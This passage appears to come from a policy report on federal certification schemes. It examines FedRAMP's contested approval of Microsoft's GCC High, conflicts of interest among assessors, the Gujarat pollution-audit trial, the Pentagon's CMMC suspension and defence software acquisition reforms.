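An assessment is worth reusing only if it covers the system that the second agency will run, which can be hard to establish. Officials at the Small Business Administration told GAO that large providers with a FedRAMP authorization also offered services that it did not cover. FedRAMP tells agencies to confirm that they are using the certified version. As the company updates that version, the assessment gradually becomes out of date unless someone keeps checking the changes.

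The risk also has to be similar. Impact levels capture some of the differences between agencies' uses, but only crudely, and they will probably work less well for general-purpose AI, because its risk depends heavily on what people ask it to do.

Finally, the second agency has to trust whoever did the testing. Congress can tell an official to presume an assessment is adequate, but the official still has reason to check it when the vendor chose and paid the assessor.

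## Are FedRAMP's reviewers and assessors independent of the vendors?

A vendor chooses and pays the firm that assesses its cloud service, so an assessor that writes harsh reports may lose clients. Agencies may also depend on a product so heavily that reviewers cannot realistically refuse to authorize it. Officials who judge a vendor may hope to work for it later. And a reviewer with too few staff has to accept vendor claims it has no time to check.

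Only some of these problems are capture, which is when an overseer or assessor serves the interests of the firms it should be checking. Capture includes an assessor softening a report to keep a client, but not an overworked reviewer missing a flaw, even though the vendor benefits just as much. The remedies differ, because changing who pays the assessor doesn't help an office that can't read all the reports it receives.

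The best-documented case is GCC High, the Microsoft cloud suite that FedRAMP approved in 2024 despite its reviewers' doubts. In March 2026, ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Much of the account comes from people on FedRAMP's side of the dispute, some anonymous, though Microsoft responded to many of its points.

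### How GCC High won approval

The Justice Department adopted GCC High first. An assessor that Microsoft had hired reviewed the product, and the department did its own review. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved it and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's Marketplace then listed GCC High as "in process", which gave Microsoft free advertising. The package reached FedRAMP for final review that April.

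FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for data-flow diagrams showing where its software encrypts and decrypts data. An email, for example, passes through several servers on its way to the recipient, and an intruder could read it on any stretch where it travels unencrypted. Microsoft said that drawing these diagrams for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, its email service. Months later, the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where encryption began and ended.

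Microsoft told ProPublica it had found "alternate ways" to share the information. John Bergin, a former Army official who became the company's main contact for the review, compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise" and said there was no standard for such drawings. But the reviewers had given Microsoft a template, and they said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail.

According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, the assessors, Coalfire and its successor Kratos, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could hardly get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism that they were unwilling to put in an official report. Kratos still recommended GCC High. It told ProPublica that it stood by the recommendation, would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and had received all the required diagrams.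 Coalfire did not answer questions. GSA said an assessor should report such problems as formal findings so that the vendor can fix them.

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already approved. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's acting director, Brian Conrad, believed it would support him in holding Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. In October he ended the talks, which meant Microsoft would have to start again. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but they still lacked the diagrams.

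The Justice Department took Microsoft's side. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin said FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, supported Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work. In a statement through Microsoft, Rogers said FedRAMP's approach was misguided and improperly dismissed the department's extensive evaluations.

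Meanwhile, GCC High kept spreading to other agencies, which treated the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. Microsoft also sold it to defence contractors such as Boeing. Some contractors began to worry that they were breaking Pentagon rules by using a product without FedRAMP approval, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP about the delay. Former employees said that Rogers also kept pressing FedRAMP to finish.

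Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. It finished reviewing only two of the suite's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. Microsoft said FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning".

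The team still recommended approval, with conditions for continued oversight. It wrote in its summary that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024 and attached a report that listed the product's deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. Microsoft says it has met the conditions. GSA did not answer questions about the product.

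### Was this capture?

FedRAMP's reviewers do not look captured by Microsoft. They pressed the company for more than three years, ended the talks and recorded their objections. In their summary, they attributed the approval to agencies' dependence on a product that was already installed. If FedRAMP had refused, the Justice Department and others would have had to move their email and files elsewhere or keep using a product that FedRAMP had publicly rejected. Microsoft benefited from that dependence, whether or not anyone meant to help it.

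The Justice Department's conduct is harder to judge. It had approved GCC High and was arguing the vendor's case against the office reviewing the product, as a captured agency might. But Rogers also had ordinary reasons to defend the decision. She had approved the product herself, replacing it would be expensive, and if FedRAMP rejected it, she would take the blame for any serious breach.

Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and said there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and her decisions on GCC High. It also hired Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general had launched the Justice Department's effort against cybersecurity fraud by contractors. Microsoft said that Monaco does no work on federal contracts and that both hires followed the ethics rules. No evidence shows that either official favoured Microsoft in the hope of a job. Such favouritism is still a risk, because officials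 can expect a vendor to remember who helped it even if no one offers them a job at the time.

The strongest evidence of capture concerns the assessors. According to the former reviewer, Kratos privately gave the government warnings that conflicted with the recommendation in its official report. A firm that feared losing a client would behave this way, but the claim rests on this one anonymous account, which Kratos rejects. FedRAMP also put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors extra training.

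Unclear standards explain some of the delay. A published example of an acceptable diagram in 2020 would have made it much harder for the two sides to argue for years about what was missing. But unclear standards can't explain the final findings, because the second team dropped the demand for diagrams and still found Microsoft's documentation inadequate.

### A small reviewer with many vendors

FedRAMP spent 480 hours on GCC High over three and a half years, or about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person. That is very little for a suite that holds some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information, and it helps explain why reviewers relied on Microsoft to show them how the system worked.

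FedRAMP has since shrunk. Its budget was halved, leaving $11 million for fiscal year 2025 and $10 million for 2026, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). Its staff fell to as few as 20 in July 2025. Waterman wanted 43 within a year, but in March 2026 ProPublica found roughly two dozen. These cuts came after the GCC High approval, so they can't have caused it, but they make it harder for FedRAMP to check whether Microsoft is meeting the conditions.

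The budget also limits how much FedRAMP can examine for itself. Waterman told MeriTalk that FedRAMP had spent $1 million on "a couple" of traditional certifications without an agency sponsor. If that means two, a hundred a year would cost $50 million, five times the whole budget. Waterman says 20x lets a smaller team handle more products, but the team still has to grow.

People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the programme has stronger oversight than in 2020. There is some evidence against the charge. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that Waterman said in July 2026 that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to agencies. That summer, FedRAMP also threatened to revoke the certifications of companies that ignored its messages.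 But checking whether a company answers messages is much easier than checking whether it encrypts its data properly, so the number of certifications that FedRAMP refuses or revokes over security problems would be better evidence.

An office this small also depends heavily on a few people. GSA put Waterman on leave around the start of August 2026, after he commented on the hiring preference for veterans, and had reinstated him by 26 August, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026). The stated reason was unrelated to vendors, but FedRAMP went without its director for several weeks during a major change to its rules.

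### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

GSA told ProPublica that having vendors pay their assessors "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards. A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good reason to doubt this. In the trial, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their environmental audits.

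Gujarat had required the audits since 1996. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the regulator. The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed certification, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

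- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

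Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop.

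Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits (one standard deviation is a typical spread between readings). Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator closed factories or cut off their power mainly for extreme violations, so factories slightly over the limit had little reason to change even when auditors reported their pollution truthfully.

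The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, without repeat visits, a better-paid auditor could take the money and still write a false report.

### How far the result applies to FedRAMP

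FedRAMP's assessors face the same basic incentive as Gujarat's auditors, and certification alone did not keep those auditors honest. But nobody has measured how often FedRAMP assessors report that a control works when it doesn't. Gujarat's 29% would be a poor guess, because American assessment firms may have more to lose from a scandal and FedRAMP's staff read their reports, whereas Gujarat's regulator barely reviewed its audits.

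Repeating an assessment is also less likely to reveal bias in cloud security than in wastewater testing. Two people who sample the same wastewater with the same equipment should get similar results. A second cloud assessor could likewise repeat a vulnerability scan or check whether former employees still have accounts. But two honest assessors might disagree about whether a security plan describes a system in enough detail, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either was biased.

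Learning a cloud system takes an assessor much longer than the day an auditor spends visiting a factory. Assigning assessors at random every year would waste much of that effort, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. For FedRAMP, three-year assignments would probably be reasonable, with a different assessor after each one.

Low audit prices were a warning sign in Gujarat. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping tests. FedRAMP can't easily look for similarly cheap assessments because it dropped its plan to collect prices.

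GCC High shows the most important limit on what more honest assessors can achieve. In Gujarat, the regulator lacked accurate information and punished the worst offenders once it had some. FedRAMP already knew that Microsoft's documentation was inadequate and approved the product anyway. More honest assessors would have given FedRAMP better evidence for refusing, but it felt unable to refuse.

### When the vendor deceives the assessor

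An independent assessor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the vendor lies. The main legal deterrent is the False Claims Act, a civil law that lets the government recover money from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. In 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced an initiative to use it against companies that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges against individuals. In December 2025, a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer for allegedly misleading the government about a cloud platform that the Army and other agencies used. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identified her employer, called "Company A" in court papers, as Accenture Federal Services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor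 Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), Hillmer claimed the platform met the FedRAMP High requirements despite repeated warnings that it lacked access controls, logging and monitoring. She also allegedly told colleagues to hide its true state from assessors during demonstrations. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud* puts the value of the government contracts at more than $250 million.

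Hillmer has pleaded not guilty to two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself. The case was still awaiting trial on 17 June 2026, when a judge denied Hillmer's request for a more detailed list of the alleged false statements (*United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia).

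According to the ruling, prosecutors say that Kratos, the firm that recommended GCC High, had identified more than 100 security controls and Pentagon requirements that the platform did not meet, and that Hillmer knew about them. That complicates the argument about assessor pay, because firms that work for vendors evidently do find serious problems. The danger is that the government won't learn about problems the vendor already knows about.

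Prosecution is slow (the alleged conduct ended in 2021) and only applies to people who knowingly deceive. It would have done little about Microsoft's missing diagrams, because FedRAMP knew they were missing. Vague disclosures are harder to prosecute. In 2025, the Justice Department learned from ProPublica that engineers in China had helped maintain GCC High. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told department officials about them before 2020. For GCC, the cheaper version, Microsoft told ProPublica that its FedRAMP documents described American "digital escorts" supervising foreign staff, but would not say whether they mentioned China. A reviewer could read a document that left out China and miss the most important fact, even if the document contained no false statement that a prosecutor could point to.

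The Justice Department also has a conflict of interest. It decides whether to pursue vendors for misleading the government, and it is a large customer that pressed for GCC High's approval. ProPublica found no public sign of a fraud case against Microsoft or anyone else involved in that approval.

### Which remedy fits which problem

| Remedy | What it would fix | Likely effect on GCC High | Main difficulty |
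|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of assessors | Vendors choosing lenient firms | Assessors might have put their doubts in the official report | Each new assessor must learn the system |
| Fees paid from a common pool | Vendors using payment or future work as pressure | Small on its own | Someone has to set fair fees for very different services |
| Spot re-checks | Assessors skipping tests or hiding bad results | Small, because FedRAMP already knew about the gaps | Many findings depend on judgment |
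| No deployment during review | Products becoming too widespread to refuse | Probably decisive | Agencies wait longer for useful software |

Random assignment and re-checks work better together, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client worth $300,000 in profit, and losing its accreditation would cost the assessor $5 million. If there is a 2% chance that FedRAMP will discover the false report and withdraw the accreditation, the assessor's expected loss is $100,000, which is less than the profit from keeping the client. At 20%, the expected loss rises to $1 million, and the assessor is better off being honest. With random assignment and pooled fees, the vendor can't offer or withhold the $300,000, so even a 2% chance may be enough to deter leniency, as long as the vendor doesn't pay the assessor secretly. This assumes that FedRAMP is willing to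 withdraw an accreditation.

Re-checks would be fairly cheap. If FedRAMP received 100 assessments a year, at $400,000 each, and re-checked parts of 20 of them for $100,000 each, the re-checks would cost $2 million a year. That is a fifth of FedRAMP's budget but only $20,000 per vendor, so it would make sense to fund them from vendors' fees. FedRAMP could also start with re-checks alone, to learn how accurate assessors are before changing how they get work.

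None of this would stop officials from favouring a future employer. A waiting period before they could join a vendor they had approved would help, but it would make government jobs less attractive, and in 2025 FedRAMP called hiring and keeping qualified staff its "single biggest risk". MeriTalk reported that Waterman proposes to solve the staffing problem with a rotating workforce of career officials and private-sector experts. This would bring in scarce skills, but some of those experts would presumably return to the companies whose products they had reviewed, so FedRAMP would need strict rules about who reviews what.

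FedRAMP needs a rule that limits deployment during review, so that agencies don't come to depend on a product before the review is finished. A complete ban would have been hard to defend when final authorization took more than a year, but it is more reasonable now that FedRAMP's final review takes less than a month. A milder rule would let an agency try a product with a small group of users, and would close the application if the vendor failed to supply essential documents within, say, six months. If FedRAMP had applied this milder rule to GCC High in 2020, far fewer agencies and contractors would have depended on the product by the time FedRAMP said no.

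20x makes such a rule easier to apply because most vendors no longer need an agency sponsor, so FedRAMP can review a product before any agency relies on it. But agencies can still adopt products before that review, as the Department of Veterans Affairs does when it approves services that lack a FedRAMP certification. Low prices can also make a product spread quickly. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares the government's recent deals for cheap AI tools with Microsoft's earlier offer of $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade, and warns that there is no such thing as a free lunch. If thousands of officials come to depend on a discounted AI tool before anyone finishes reviewing it, FedRAMP will find it as hard to refuse as it found GCC High.

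## What happened when the Pentagon required cybersecurity certification from its suppliers?

While FedRAMP assesses cloud services that agencies use, the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) assesses suppliers' own computers, because a company that makes a missile part may keep drawings of it on an office server. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the scheme's outside assessments, four months before they were due to become a common condition of defence contracts.

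### Why suppliers' own word was not enough

Much of the sensitive material suppliers hold is "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but the government must still protect. Since 2017, defence contractors that handle it have had to follow a NIST standard, Special Publication 800-171. Its 110 requirements include staff training and two-factor login. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to report whether they complied.

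Audits suggested that many contractors lacked required controls. The 2019 audit of nine contractors had found many controls missing. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors and found all of them in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. These samples are too small to show how common violations are among the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 suppliers, and a violation could mean one missing control or many. But the audits are good evidence that self-attestation was unreliable.

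Some contractors have paid to settle allegations that they misreported their cybersecurity. In June 2026, Logzone agreed to pay roughly $500,000 over its nearly perfect self-assessment score, which a Pentagon audit had found wildly inaccurate, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026). *Update on the CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, lists larger settlements of $4.6 million with MORSE Corp and $875,000 with the Georgia Tech Research Corporation. It adds that a company is liable for a false statement even if nobody breaks into its systems.

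Penalties do little to deter false claims when audits are rare, just as a small chance of being caught may not deter a FedRAMP assessor from being lenient. Sending an assessor to every company makes lying much riskier, provided the assessor reports honestly.

### What each level requires

The Pentagon office making a purchase chooses a CMMC level based on how sensitive the supplier's information will be. The table is based on GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

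| Level | Information the supplier handles | Security requirements | Who assesses the supplier | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The supplier itself | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The supplier itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessment centre | Every three years |

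Federal contract information is any information that a company receives or produces under a government contract and that the government does not intend to publish. A firm that delivers office chairs to a base might hold nothing more sensitive than a delivery schedule, so it would need only Level 1. A machine shop that receives a controlled drawing of a missile fin would need a Level 2 assessment by an outside assessor. Suppliers at every level must confirm each year that they still meet the requirements.

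The outside assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the security measures. The company pays the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in FedRAMP. To do this work, assessment firms must themselves pass a government assessment at Level 2, but passing shows only that their own computers are secure, not that they will report honestly on a client's security.

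Like Cyber Essentials, CMMC is close to a developer-level condition, but a company can limit the certification's scope by keeping government information on a separate network. CSIS lists such a network among the things a contractor may need to buy. As with FedRAMP, private customers therefore probably benefit more when the supplier is a small machine shop with one network than when it is a large manufacturer that can keep its defence work on a separate one.

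### From launch to Phase 1

In its defence law for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for suppliers. The Pentagon launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and contracted a private body, now called the Cyber AB, to accredit assessors at no cost to the government. Suppliers objected to the scheme's complexity and the price of outside assessments. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, were especially worried.

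In November 2021, the Pentagon announced a simpler version of CMMC with fewer levels and more self-assessment. It took until October 2024 to finalize the rule that established the programme, and almost another year to finalize the rule that put CMMC into contracts. In March 2025, the new administration was demanding that agencies remove ten rules for each one they added. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) reported that Bostjanick, a Pentagon official, still had "a hope and a prayer" of starting by mid-year.

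Phase 1 finally began on 10 November 2025, with self-assessments. Phase 2, a year later, would require many companies to get an outside assessment before competing for contracts involving controlled information. Phase 3 would add Level 3 assessments in November 2027, and Phase 4 would extend CMMC to all covered contracts a year after that.

### Too few assessors for the deadline

About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. As of December 2025, the Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms, and 290 of the 633 certified assessors were qualified to lead an assessment.

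If all 80,000 companies needed an assessment every three years, assessors would have to complete about 26,700 a year. With one lead assessor on each, every lead would have to finish 92 a year, or nearly two a week. The phases would have spread out the early demand, and more assessors were in training, but the number of assessors would still have needed to grow quickly. GAO counted the assessors but not the certificates they had issued, which would have been a better measure of whether the system could keep up.

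Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not formally assessed this risk because it was outside their control, and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers would undermine the programme's purpose of checking that companies had done what they promised. Waivers also would not help every subcontractor, since the Pentagon considered them inappropriate for some contracts.

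The Pentagon's own staff were not ready either. By September 2025, only 267 had completed the introductory CMMC course. The programme office thought that about 113,000 people, 70% of the relevant staff, should take it within a year. The training matters because buyers decide which level a contract needs. CSIS reports that government solicitations, and the large "prime" contractors that hire smaller ones, increasingly required Level 2 from small firms whose work did not currently involve controlled information. The primes were partly protecting themselves in case they had to share such information later.

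### What certification costs

When the Pentagon redesigned the scheme, it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's estimate for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 was about $102,000. Only about $31,000 of that would go to the assessment firm, and most of the rest would cover the company's own work preparing documents and taking part in the assessment.

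These estimates assume that the company already meets the 110 requirements. The Pentagon left out the cost of meeting them because contractors had been required to do so since 2017. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, puts the total at up to about $594,000, which can include new equipment, software licences and security staff.

People often confuse the cost of an outside assessment with the total cost. Washington Technology, for example, reported SBA's figure as the cost of the assessment alone. If the $102,000 and $594,000 estimates are both roughly right for the same company, the assessment accounts for about a sixth of the total. Suspending it would then leave an honest contractor with most of the cost, because the contractor must still meet the standard.

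Even so, $102,000 is a lot for a small supplier, which may have to pay before it wins any work. The Pentagon declined to promise to reimburse the cost of repeat assessments. Companies with fixed-price contracts would have to build their costs into later bids, so an established supplier with a compliant network would have an advantage over a newcomer. Taxpayers would also bear some of the cost. A Pentagon official told Federal News Network in 2025 that contractors were "going to pass it on to the government".

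### The case for suspending Phase 2

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, announced the suspension on 13 July 2026. Davies wrote in the memo that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry rapidly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*; FCA is the False Claims Act). The decision was part of a wider push for speed that also affected how the Pentagon approves software.

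Contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Self-assessments, the 110 security requirements and some government-led checks stayed in force.

The burden on small firms was the main reason for the suspension. SBA (2026) said the suspension followed months of discussions in which small businesses warned about the cost. The cost is a serious concern for the Pentagon because a supplier that gives up defence work may be the only maker of some component. The argument for suspension would be more persuasive with a count of the suppliers that had left because of the assessments rather than the older security requirements.

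Davies also objected that an assessment shows a company's security only at one moment, and called for continuous checks that keep pace with the threat (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years. But a self-assessment also covers only one moment, and nobody independent confirms it, so the suspension makes the problem worse until the Pentagon introduces something better.

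Another complaint was that the Pentagon marks controlled information inconsistently. If one office marks a drawing as controlled and another sends out a similar one unmarked, the supplier can't tell which of its computers the rules cover. It may then pay to secure more computers than necessary or leave sensitive information exposed. Clearer marking would help suppliers under either kind of assessment, so the complaint is a strong argument for reforming how the Pentagon marks information but a weak one for dropping outside assessors.

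Davies also pointed out that CMMC protects data but does not help a factory keep running after a cyberattack. The Pentagon needs more ammunition quickly, so a stopped production line could be as damaging as a stolen drawing. Extra requirements for factory equipment would address this but add to the cost.

### The case against

Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). Assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that its suppliers were following federal policy, and Davies admitted that it still had to find an answer. The question was a good one, although the assessors had an obvious financial interest in it. David Berteau, a former head of a contractors' trade association, told Washington Technology that the Pentagon was back to self-assessment and had made no progress in ten years.

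There was already reason to doubt the scores the Pentagon would rely on. In August, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors' self-assessment scores had reached a record high, even though contractors themselves doubted them. Security might have improved, or companies might have learned what score a contracting officer wants to see.

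The suspension was also unfair to companies that had prepared on time. A supplier that paid $100,000 to get certified now has to bid against rivals that spent nothing. It may recover some of the money if customers value the certificate, but it is worse off in competitions decided mainly on price.

### What the review found

The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. Its members came from several Pentagon offices, the White House and SBA, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). SBA was not neutral, since it had pressed for relief before the suspension and publicly praised the suspension afterwards. However, Davies held separate meetings with the Cyber AB, assessment firms and small businesses.

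The request for comments drew over 1,100 responses and more than 10,000 pages. The Pentagon formalized the suspension on 3 September. On 9 September, Davies said that more than half of the respondents favoured putting the programme on hold and seeking "some level of reform". This shows considerable dissatisfaction, but respondents were not a random sample of suppliers, and those who support some reform may still want outside assessments to continue.

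The detailed responses fit the Pentagon's explanation less well. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarizes an October investigation by Federal News Network, which obtained internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some objected to the price of outside assessments. Most of these costs come from meeting the standard, which the suspension left in place.

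The task force was due to deliver its final report by mid-September. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, including more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking and clearer rules about which systems count. In the longer term, the Pentagon could give credit for work done under other security frameworks, allow different timelines for fixing some gaps, or adopt the newer, May 2024 version of the NIST standard. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. As of 30 October, these were only options, and the Pentagon had set no new deadline.

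### How a cancelled deadline affects later investment

Suppose a certificate costs $100,000 and a company expects $150,000 in profit from contracts that will soon require one. If it pays now, it makes $50,000 whether or not the government keeps to the deadline. If it waits and the deadline holds, it loses the contracts and makes nothing. If it waits and the government cancels the deadline, it makes the full $150,000.

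A company that is 90% sure the deadline will hold expects to gain only $15,000 by waiting, so it pays for the certificate. If a previous cancellation has reduced its confidence to 50%, the expected gain rises to $75,000 and the company waits. Paying early makes sense only if the company is at least two-thirds sure. Doubt about the deadline is a worse problem than ordinary uncertainty about winning a contract, because a company that ignores a requirement that is later cancelled still gets the business.

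DefenseScoop reported that, even before the suspension, misconceptions about CMMC and its years of delay had led some vendors to put off acting. An assessment firm that trained staff for a rush of work in November 2026 may likewise hesitate to train more for the next date, so a restarted Phase 2 could face an even worse shortage of assessors.

So far, though, most companies do not seem to have stopped pursuing certification. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 78.2% of contractors were still working towards certification or already had an outside assessor's Level 2 certificate. Another 21.9% had delayed certification or significantly slowed work on it, and 20.3% had paused spending on it. At least three-quarters reported no change in their spending on various kinds of cybersecurity. Redspin, which ran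 the survey, is an assessment company, and contractors that answer its questions are probably more committed to certification than average. The survey also came too soon to show what companies will do if the suspension lasts for years.

Private contracts may keep some suppliers under pressure to get certified. Only 23.3% of prime contractors in the survey were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, while 39.5% had yet to decide. A prime contractor that already requires certification in its contracts may prefer to keep the requirement, since a leak from a subcontractor could damage its own business. Three-quarters of respondents also saw value in Level 2 certification beyond eligibility for contracts, most often because it gave them independent confirmation of their security.

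The Pentagon will need companies to believe its next deadline, including any it sets under a 2025 law on security requirements for AI suppliers. It could make a deadline more credible by first checking that there are enough assessors, and by starting with the contracts that involve the most sensitive information. It could also promise to reimburse companies that certify early if it later drops the requirement. In the example, a full refund would make early certification worth at least as much as waiting, no matter how likely the company thought cancellation was.

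## Did defence software reforms speed up buying without weakening checks?

The Pentagon has complained that a CMMC assessment shows a company's security only at one moment. The same is true of software approvals, because developers keep changing the product. The Pentagon has tried to replace one-off approvals with evidence that developers produce continuously, while also buying software faster. An approval scheme for AI would need to solve the same problem.

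### An old diagnosis

Congress ordered the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the defence secretary, to study military software. The board's report, *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), concluded that the Pentagon still treated software much like hardware.

Settling the requirements, building the product and then testing it makes sense for a ship, because a shipyard needs finished drawings before it cuts steel, but it works badly for software. Officials write a long list of requirements, users see nothing for years, and the security review comes last, when a serious flaw is most expensive to fix. According to GAO's *Defense Software Acquisitions* (2023), this older method could take more than ten years to deliver software. Agile development, the usual commercial method, aims to deliver something useful in less than a year and then improve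 it in small steps.

McQuade and colleagues called speed the most important measure for managing software. They argued that slow delivery is dangerous because troops go without tools they need. They also argued that the Pentagon often misunderstood how speed and security are related.

Faster releases can improve security. Suppose flaws come to light at random times and a team fixes each one in its next release. A known flaw then stays open for an average of three months if the team releases every six months, or one week if it releases every two weeks. But releasing every two weeks also gives the team 26 chances a year to introduce a new flaw, instead of two. Each release is smaller, which lowers the risk, but frequent releases make the software safer only if every one gets a proper check.

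Little of this was new in 2019. McQuade and colleagues reviewed 37 years of earlier reports and wrote that a Defense Science Board study from 1987 "pretty much said it all". The Pentagon still hadn't fixed the problem decades later, so a correct diagnosis was not enough. This time, McQuade and colleagues also drafted legislation for a separate way of buying software.

### What each reform changed

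The Pentagon set up that separate process, the Software Acquisition Pathway, in 2020. A programme on the pathway starts with a short statement of need and is supposed to get working software to users within about a year. It also signs a user agreement committing future users to regular feedback. Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* describes joint government and industry teams that use automated tools to build, test and certify their software. For example, a team making a tool for scheduling aircraft repairs might first release a version for one base, then use the mechanics' complaints to decide what to build next. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed weapon programmes to make the pathway their preferred choice for software.

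Another reform made two contracting methods the default for software on the pathway. An "other transaction" is an agreement exempt from most ordinary federal purchasing rules, so the Pentagon and the company negotiate its terms. In a "commercial solutions opening", the Pentagon describes a problem, companies propose solutions, and officials pursue the promising ones without first writing a detailed specification. These methods can shorten the wait for a contract without weakening the security review, because the software still needs an ATO. But standard security clauses do not automatically apply to an other transaction. If the government relied on a standard clause to require AI safety practices, officials would have to negotiate it into each of these agreements.

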